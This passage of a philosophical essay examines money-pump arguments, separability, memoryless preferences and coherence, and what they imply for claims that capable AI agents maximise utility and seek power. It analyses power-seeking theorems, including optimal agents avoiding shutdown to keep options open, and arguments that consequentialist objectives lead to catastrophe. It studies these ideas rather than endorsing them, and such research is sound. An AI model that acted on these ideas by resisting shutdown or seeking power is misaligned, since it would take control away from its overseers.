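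Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If she refuses the first offer, she can't accept the second, because A⁼ is worse than A⁻. If she refuses the third, she can't accept the fourth, because B⁻ is worse than B. She will end up with either the album or the egg and pay nothing for it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves more general theorems of this kind to dispute John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences end up following strictly worse strategies. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that willingly shut down when somebody presses a button.

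Gustafsson replied to Thornley in a forum discussion that his own objection isn't about how good the agent's memory is. When the collector has to choose between A⁻ and B, she can no longer get A, and A⁻ isn't worse than anything she can still get. He argues that having been able to get A earlier gives her no reason to refuse A⁻ now. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since she could also avoid them by having complete preferences. He also sees no reason why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

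This is a reasonable view of what the collector has reason to do. But Thornley wants to know how advanced agents will behave, and that doesn't depend on whether rationality requires the rule. According to Gustafsson, following a plan whenever one doesn't prefer to break it conflicts with separability only if one claims that rationality requires it. A collector who does this out of habit would make permissible choices at the last step and never lose a dollar.

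Gustafsson does have a reply, since he argues that it is irrational for her to give up the egg in the two-offer case even if she is certain that she would then keep the album:

- If she swapped the egg for the album and the album for A⁻, she would have made an irrational sequence of choices.
- At least one of the two choices would then be irrational. By separability, it isn't the second, so it must be the first.
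- Whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what she in fact does later. So it is irrational even if she keeps the album.

The last step is hard to accept. Gustafsson agrees that an agent's *beliefs* about its later choices can affect what is rational now, and his backward reasoning depends on such beliefs. A collector who knows her own habit correctly believes that giving up the egg will get her the album and nothing worse.

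### Preferring a state and moving to it

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist raises a more basic worry about these arguments. People often draw preferences as arrows between states, and an arrow from one state to another can mean either that the agent would rather be in the second state or that the agent will move there when it can.

Even without a cycle, the best move can be to a less preferred state. Suppose a clerk would most like to be a doctor and would least like to be a student, but can become a doctor only by studying first. He should become a student, which means moving against an arrow, to a state he likes less. If he only followed the arrows, he would stay a clerk.

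nostalgebraist then applies this to cycles. If the states include everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes all the way round and returns to the same state has lost nothing. If the agent cares about money, the states have to include its money, and then it doesn't return to the same state. But an agent that can plan will see this coming and needn't follow the arrows. So the pump works only on an agent that can't plan, and such an agent would do badly with perfectly sensible preferences too.

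This is right about the standard pump, and Gustafsson says much the same. But it doesn't cover the pump in which the coffee drinker pays at the first offer, because there she does plan, and she pays because she correctly predicts her later choices. To explain how she could avoid this pump, we have to say that she should choose differently at the last offer, which returns us to the question of separability.

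A commenter on the post gives a simpler case. A diner with cyclic preferences over three pizzas orders one of them for free. The waiter then repeatedly offers to change her order for $1, and she knows how many offers he will make. Planning ahead limits her loss to $1, because she refuses every offer until the last, but she still pays for a pizza she could have ordered for free at the start.

Another commenter replies that an agent's preferences should concern whole histories of the world, not states at a moment. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays might pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She keeps returning to the same shirt with less money, but she isn't being money-pumped, because she gets the history she wants. She would be money-pumped if she had a ticket for a red shirt next Monday and, for that day, preferred yellow to red, green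 to yellow, and red to green. She would swap the red ticket for yellow and yellow for green, then pay $1 to get red back. She would gain nothing for her dollar, because all the tickets are for the same day.

nostalgebraist objects that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that if they are what preferences are about, rationality requires very little of those preferences. The commenter answers that we can group histories that the agent doesn't care to distinguish, such as all those in which she wears red on Monday and has a certain amount of money. Pumps then work whenever the trades themselves make no difference to what she wants. Steven Byrnes suggests a similar restriction, which is to compare states of the world at one particular future time. This makes cycles easy to identify, but it leaves out agents that care about how they get there.

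### Separability without memorylessness

If outcomes are whole trajectories, an agent can care about its past and still satisfy separability. After route A, the matching agent compares only AC and AD, and takes exit C. After route B, it compares only BC and BD, and takes exit D. It can ignore the trips it has given up because every remaining trip includes the route it took.

We can prove this for any utility function u over whole trajectories, at least when the decision tree is finite. Suppose that at each choice point the agent picks the option with the highest expected value of u, given that it will choose the same way later. To calculate that value, it needs only the trajectories it can still reach, their utilities and their probabilities. Changing a branch it has left behind, such as closing exit C after route A once it has taken route B, doesn't affect the calculation, so its choices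 satisfy separability. Since u can be the matching agent's utility function, separability doesn't imply memoryless preferences.

Separability involves comparing situations in which the agent has the same past but left different branches behind, while memorylessness involves comparing situations in which the agent has different pasts but the same possible continuations.

A trader can't pump this agent either. The value of a plan at any point is the probability-weighted average of its values at the possible next points, so making the best choice at each later point also gives the best plan from the start. Paying for something the agent could have for free would lower its expected utility, so it won't pay.

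This may still look like a money pump to somebody who ignores the agent's route. Suppose chance picks the route each day, each exit requires a ticket, and a seller at the junction will swap tickets for a fee worth 0.1. The agent starts with a ticket for C. On Monday it comes by route B and pays to swap the ticket for D. On Tuesday it comes by route A and pays to swap back. It now has its original ticket and has paid 0.2, but it has made two matching trips, each worth 1, for a total of 1.8 after fees. If it had refused both swaps, it would have made only one matching trip, for a total of 1, so the fees bought a second matching trip that it could not have had for free.

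Memoryless preferences, however, don't protect an agent from money pumps. The variance-penalising agent described earlier has memoryless preferences but can still be exploited. If it subtracts three times the variance from its mean total, its best plan is to choose the opposite of its first reward, which scores 1. But if it chooses separably, it will take a second reward of 1 whatever came first, because it prefers a certain total of 2 to 1, and of 1 to 0. This scores only 0.75. It would therefore pay 0.2 in advance for a device that forces it to follow its best plan, leaving it with a certain 0.8, even though it could have followed the same plan for free.

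Separability implies memorylessness only with a further premise about outcomes. If we describe the outcomes at the junction as "exit C" and "exit D", the agent faces the same two outcomes after either route, so separability requires its preference between them to be the same whichever route it took. But this description omits the route, which the agent cares about, so it doesn't give final outcomes in Gustafsson's sense. Omitting the route assumes that it doesn't matter, just as the state-only ranking premise does in the argument from time consistency.

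Gustafsson's views about sunk costs do not clearly support this description. He objects to caring about past intentions and missed opportunities, but the route one took actually happened, so caring about it may be rational even if caring about an earlier plan is not. He also accepts that circumstances can change what an outcome means. Someone might reasonably feel differently about staying at home when the alternative was a trip to Rome than when it was a mountaineering trip, because staying at home would be cowardly only in the second case.

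The boundary isn't sharp. A driver who promised a friend to collect a parcel seems entitled to care about her promise when she reaches the junction. If she had promised only herself, the promise would look a lot like a plan, and Gustafsson would have to say that she shouldn't care about it for its own sake. He may be right, or it may be reasonable for people to value keeping their resolutions. Separability can't settle the question, because it applies only after we have decided which differences between outcomes an agent may care about.

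## What follows for arguments that reward maximisers converge

Some predictions about advanced AI assume that capable agents will resemble one another whatever their developers trained them to do. Two of these often appear together. The maximisation claim is that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility. The instrumental convergence claim is that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power.

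Either claim could be true without the other. The matching agent maximises expected utility but wants only an exit that matches its route. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences about sugar doesn't maximise expected utility, yet money is as useful to her as to anybody else.

### The premises

The argument from reward to expected utility has four premises. The words in italics give the kind of memorylessness that each one uses.

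1. The agent's own goal is to maximise the expected total of a Markov reward. *A memoryless reward.*
2. An agent with this goal ranks lotteries over trajectories by their expected return. *None.*
3. An agent that ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. *None.*
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility. *None.*

The conclusion that reward maximisers converge doesn't need a memoryless reward, since a reward that depended on the whole history would work as well. The argument's weak point is that a trained agent may not adopt its training reward as its own goal. Defenders of the maximisation claim can avoid this problem by arguing that incoherence is a disadvantage, so agents or their makers will remove it. If the disadvantage is vulnerability to money pumps, their argument relies on decision-tree separability, which is a memoryless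 standard of rational choice but doesn't imply memoryless preferences.

Getting from expected utility to similar means takes four more premises:

5. The agent's utility depends only on the state in which a trajectory ends. *Memoryless preferences, and path-obliviousness as well.*
6. What the agent can still bring about depends only on its current state. *A memoryless world.*
7. We know so little about the agent's goal that every end state is equally likely to be its favourite. *None.*
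8. The agent faces a choice in which one option leaves more end states within reach than the other. *None.*

If all of these conditions hold, the agent will probably take the option that keeps more outcomes reachable. The argument doesn't have to assume a memoryless policy, because an agent loses nothing by using one if neither its utility nor the way its world changes depends on the path it took.

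### Any behaviour maximises some utility

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that we can predict almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from the maximisation claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact twitches it makes after each possible history, and 0 to anything else, the creature maximises expected utility. The +1/−1 reward made any deterministic memoryless policy optimal in the same way, and Shah's construction extends this to policies that depend on the past.

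Shah concludes that we can't infer goal-directed behaviour from expected-utility maximisation. All behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility, and plenty of behaviour is harmless, so the description can't imply danger.

Shah's construction works because the utility may depend on every detail of the history. A Markov reward on fixed states can't make "C after A, D after B" strictly better than always taking the same exit. So Shah's objection is decisive against an argument that relies only on coherence, but it doesn't show that any behaviour can be described as maximising a Markov reward on fixed states.

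Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, applies Shah's point to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that strong optimisation should remove any incoherence that is cheap to detect. Ngo asks what coherence could mean for an agent that we only observe making one choice after another. He considers two definitions:

- Outcomes are snapshots of the world at an instant. An agent is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always maximises the value of the next state plus the expected value of the best continuation from there.
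- Outcomes are whole trajectories. No behaviour can then be incoherent, for Shah's reason.

Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in, this is incoherent. Repeating the loop gives her the average of the three cities' values, minus the fares, while staying in the best city gives her at least that average for free. If her preferences are over trajectories, the payments can be coherent, because she may like travelling in a loop.

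A Markov reward is more permissive than Ngo's first definition because it can depend on transitions between states as well as on the states themselves. If a traveller values each ride between cities at $60 and doesn't care which city she is in, her best policy is to ride in circles forever. Her preferences are memoryless as well as coherent, because her reward depends only on the latest step.

Ngo also thinks that defining preferences over snapshots of the world excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but there may be no single snapshot with enough information to determine whether this happened. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

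If we take snapshots literally, they also make too much behaviour count as coherent. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and has new memories, so she isn't in the state she left, and her choices never contradict one another. We can find a contradiction only by ignoring such differences, as we normally do without thinking when somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. But the axioms don't determine which differences to ignore.

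Ngo therefore recommends predicting behaviour with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions, although he stood by the general point.

One possible repair is to group together trajectories that no developer, user or competitor would ever distinguish, and to define utility over the groups. Such a utility function couldn't reward one exact sequence of twitches, but it could still reward keeping a promise or dividing treats fairly, because people do distinguish trajectories in those ways. Coherence would then rule out some behaviour while allowing preferences to depend on the past.

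### Coherence as a pressure

Grace replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas predictions about AI are about what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without ruling any out. She adds that coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function to fit that behaviour.

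In one example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't use the morning classes. An observer could suppose the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it only wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

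Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent might correct itself, the process that produces it might favour coherence, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. Levine (2026) similarly suggests that competition may select for agents that we can model well as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them to.

Grace expects a corrected agent to resemble the old one, with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent with no settled view about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of trades. The corrected agent will also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer works against itself. Grace therefore thinks coherence pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, and at least weakly towards danger.

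However, this pressure doesn't push agents towards ignoring the past. Grace mentions an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This agent is already coherent, so it has no obvious internal reason to change. The same is true of the matching agent and of a driver who keeps her promises.

Pressure could also come from outside the system. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. But avoiding such losses pushes the system towards your preferences, which may also depend on the past.

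Grace is cautious about the strength of the effect. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence axiom in well-known experiments. She assumes that an incoherent agent would want to reform, but isn't certain that it should by its own standards. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. Her reply answers the charge that coherence is irrelevant to behaviour, but predicting how an agent will behave still requires knowing what it cares about.

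### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell avoid Shah's objection by restricting what the agent can care about. In their toy theorem, time runs from 0 to T, and the current state and action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time and the current state, but the value of a trajectory depends only on its state at T.

If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal *only* in this trivial case. Suppose an agent can move from any of three rooms to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the first room must be at least as valuable as the other two, because the agent stays there when it could have ended up in either of them. The same is true of the second and third rooms, so all three must be equally valuable.

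The general proof works backwards from the end:

1. The value of being in state s at time t is the highest value among the states the agent can move to next, V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1). A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest available value.
2. Suppose that, at the same time, two different states both give access to x and y. The policy moves to x from one and to y from the other. If the policy is optimal, x must be at least as valuable as y, and y at least as valuable as x, so their values are equal.
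3. An optimal policy preserves the value of its current state all the way to the end. The final state it reaches from x must therefore have the same value as the final state it reaches from y.
4. Link two final states whenever the policy's choices force their values to be equal, whether in this way or through a cycle of choices. If the links connect all the final states, only uniform values make the policy optimal.
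5. If the links don't connect them all, they divide the final states into groups. The policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have linked them. We can therefore put the groups in order and assign higher values to the ones the policy favours, which makes the policy optimal for values that aren't uniform.

The argument needs no trader or money pump. A version also holds for nearly optimal policies, because inconsistent choices then force the values to be close instead of equal. The argument doesn't extend easily to an agent that is unsure which state it is in, since the values of earlier states no longer determine what it should do.

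The argument requires that the agent get no reward before the end. If the agent in the three rooms earned 1 each time it stayed where it was, always staying would be the only optimal policy. We could make any policy optimal by adding large enough rewards along the way. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence restricts behaviour when an agent acts for the sake of something distant. If an agent looks incoherent by their test, we can still describe it as a utility maximiser, but short-range rewards must then dominate its behaviour.

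A Markov reward may be nonzero at every step, so knowing that an agent maximises one isn't enough to apply the theorem. We also have to know that the reward comes only at the end and depends only on the final state.

Wentworth and Lorell note that their agent has no memory apart from the state, and that they would probably add one to derive an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way. At the junction, an agent without memory can't follow "C after A, D after B" because it can't tell which route it took. A memory would let it follow this plan, but the plan would be optimal only if the values were uniform. Both exits are available after either route, so if C and D are the only final states, taking C in one case and D in the other is optimal only if they have the same value. Because the theorem attaches values only to final states, it would exclude the matching agent's goal even if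 the agent had a memory.

If the final state records the route, there are four final states: AC, AD, BC and BD. After route A the agent can reach only AC or AD, and after route B only BC or BD, so it never makes inconsistent choices between the same two states. Its plan is optimal if AC and BD have a value of 1 and the others 0. In general, if an agent always starts in the same state and only one path leads to each state, every deterministic policy is optimal for some non-uniform assignment of values to states.

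A language model is one such agent if its state is all the text so far and it receives a single score at the end of its response. In that case, the theorem does not rule out any deterministic way of writing.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study instrumental convergence in a standard reinforcement-learning setting, where an agent moves forever through a finite set of states and maximises a discounted sum of state-based rewards. They prove that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

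In a simplified case, an agent can accept shutdown or go to a junction with three exits, each leading to a different end state. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, including shutdown. Suppose γ is close enough to 1 that the delay at the junction hardly matters. If four different rewards are shuffled among the four end states, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements. In the other three-quarters, the agent does best to avoid shutdown.

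This setting assumes that the world and the reward are both memoryless. The preferences are memoryless too, but they aren't path-oblivious, because the agent collects a reward in every state it passes through. The theorem also requires the reward to attach to states. "Most reward functions" refers to a count of possible rewards, not a forecast of which ones developers will choose. Someone who rewards a robot for tidying a room isn't equally likely to choose every reshuffling of the same reward values across states, many of which would be absurd.

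Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Thorstad thinks the theorems don't prove what they are supposed to prove and give little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney's own objections are that they assume a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards over time, and that they make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. He therefore tries to prove something more general.

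### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each of at least three possible final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but he doubts the argument that optimisation will produce such agents by eliminating those that accept sure losses. His work therefore bears on instrumental convergence but does not support the claim that optimisation will produce maximisers.

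To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about.

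Tarsney compares two options, here called X and Y, in four ways:

| X gives more power than Y when | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More often than Y |
| Every lottery in Y lies in the interior of the set that X offers, so X allows a small change in any direction | Almost certainly |
| The first condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | At least as often as Y |
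| The second condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | More often than Y |

The first result holds because extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and for some range of goals one of them is better than anything in Y. In the second case, the agent can start from its favourite lottery in Y and use X to shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers X.

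These results support some familiar examples. An agent can't affect the outcome after it is destroyed. If it survives, it could presumably produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it may also have other options. Free information can't reduce its options either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

But real options usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option rarely contains everything in another. Relabelling outcomes allows more comparisons but gives a weaker result. In Tarsney's counterexample, Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's lottery into the first of X's, so X contains a relabelled copy of Y plus another lottery. Yet an agent chooses Y if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and X if it prefers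 outcome 2 to outcome 1. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to choose X or Y.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent chooses between the power to eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, and the power to raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to eliminate that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict the choice without knowing whether agents tend to like many outcomes or few.

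An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an expected-utility maximiser, no option can be better than absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, although serious drawbacks or risks could still deter the agent from pursuing it. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about future agents from his results if those agents live among many others of comparable strength.

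The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that, under some definitions of "power", the claim that power is valuable is uninteresting because it follows from what the word means. Tarsney replies that his own results have consequences beyond a choice between free options. If X allows improvement in every direction, an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance of getting X.

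Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. If each friend in a group would accept anyone's suggestion for pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the toppings. The conclusion that agents will conflict also requires the premise that they want different things and won't defer to one another.

The larger gap is between random goals and the goals that future AI agents will have. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't argued that the two will be at all similar.

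### From memoryless preferences to goals about end states

In the informal argument for instrumental convergence, a goal is an end state that the agent wants to reach, and power is a means of reaching it. If only the end state matters, the agent's preferences must be path-oblivious, a much stronger condition than memorylessness.

An agent that adds up rewards for its routes and exits has memoryless preferences, but it still cares which route it took to an exit unless the routes earn the same reward. Even ordinary impatience violates path-obliviousness, because an impatient agent prefers a fast path to a good place over a slow path to the same place.

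This difference can determine whether an agent seeks more options. Suppose a barrier blocks exit D, and the agent can remove it before reaching the junction. Exit C is worth 1. Exit D is equally likely to lead to a clear road worth 2 or a traffic jam worth 0, and the agent learns which at the junction. If it leaves the barrier in place, it takes C and gets 1. If it removes the barrier, it can choose the better exit, for an expected value of 1.5. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will therefore remove the barrier.

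If the agent receives a reward of −1 for removing the barrier, it leaves the barrier in place, because removal otherwise gains it only 0.5. Its reward is Markov, and its preferences are coherent, memoryless and even additive. So even if rational preferences must be memoryless, this agent has no reason to acquire more options. The case for instrumental convergence also requires showing that the agent doesn't care *how* it reaches the end state.

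If the end state records whether the barrier still stands, the penalty becomes part of the end state's value, and the preferences become path-oblivious. But then removing the barrier no longer leaves every original option open, because after removing it the agent can't reach an exit with the barrier intact.

Tarsney's framework faces the same trade-off. He doesn't restrict what an outcome may include, so we can treat a whole trajectory as an outcome. But then two different first moves never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer every outcome the other does. Even surviving no longer offers every outcome that being destroyed does. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, but it can't produce a trajectory in which somebody destroyed it.

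The only comparisons left are those made after relabelling, and in simple cases these amount to counting trajectories. Suppose an agent acts three times and always has two actions available, whatever it did before. Each first action leads to four of the eight possible trajectories, so a randomly chosen favourite is equally likely to begin with either action. Now suppose one first action leads to shutdown, after which only one trajectory is possible, while the other still leads to four. A randomly chosen favourite then has a four in five chance of being a trajectory that avoids shutdown. So letting goals depend on the path removes the expected tendency to seek options only in some cases.

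Tarsney considers a similar case, in which agents have preferences about their own actions. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power may refuse power even when it would help in other ways, so no result could show that almost every agent seeks power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. This seems reasonable if goals are drawn at random, but they aren't when developers deliberately train an agent to avoid seizing control.

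### Keeping both exits open

The matching agent shows that a preference about the past can remove or create a reason to keep options open. Suppose exit D will close unless the agent pays a fee before it sets out. The table gives the largest fee each of four agents would pay, where each agent gets 1 if it achieves its own goal and 0 otherwise.

| Goal | The agent chooses its route | Chance chooses the route |
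|---|---|---|
| Leave by C | 0 | 0 |
| Leave by D | 1 | 1 |
| Match the exit to the route (AC or BD) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mismatch them (AD or BC) | 0 | 0.5 |

When the agents choose their own routes, neither path-based goal gives them a reason to pay. If only exit C is open, the matching agent takes route A and the mismatching agent takes route B, so both are certain to achieve their goals. If we knew only that an agent wanted a particular exit, and thought that exit was equally likely to be C or D, we would give the agent an even chance of paying.

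When chance picks between the routes with equal probability, each path-based agent achieves its goal half the time if only exit C is open and every time if both exits are open. Each would therefore pay up to 0.5 to have the second exit open. Both would now pay a small fee, but only one of the two agents that care about where they end up would. The path-based agents care about the past in the same way as when they choose the route themselves, but they can no longer make up for a missing exit by choosing a different route.

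### Other reasons to expect goals about outcomes

Neither coherence nor memorylessness implies goals about end states, so defenders of instrumental convergence need another reason to expect such goals. Grace suggests that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If so, training is unlikely to produce the twitching creature. But points and clicks accumulate over a trajectory, so an agent that wants them isn't path-oblivious unless its state includes the running total.

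A better reason is that developers often want results they don't know how to achieve. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a developer who rewards an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. They contrast this with objectives that score actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people.

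A "consequentialist" in their sense can take the path into account, because an outcome can be a whole trajectory of observations. For a coding agent, an outcome might include every future request, all the data the agent takes in, and its test logs. A reward over such outcomes can depend on whether the agent kept an earlier promise, provided the observations show this.

Marklund and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Their argument starts from a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent maximises an approximation. It doesn't depend on different agents seeking power.

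They compare two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition, which would probably be much worse. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They argue that to avoid catastrophe without limiting the agent's capabilities, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

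This argument for a common danger applies whether or not agents care about the past. It still assumes that the agent maximises the objective its developers give it, and that most outcomes are nearly worthless to those developers compared with leaving things as they are. Whether it applies to real systems also depends on how much those systems learn about people's preferences in training.
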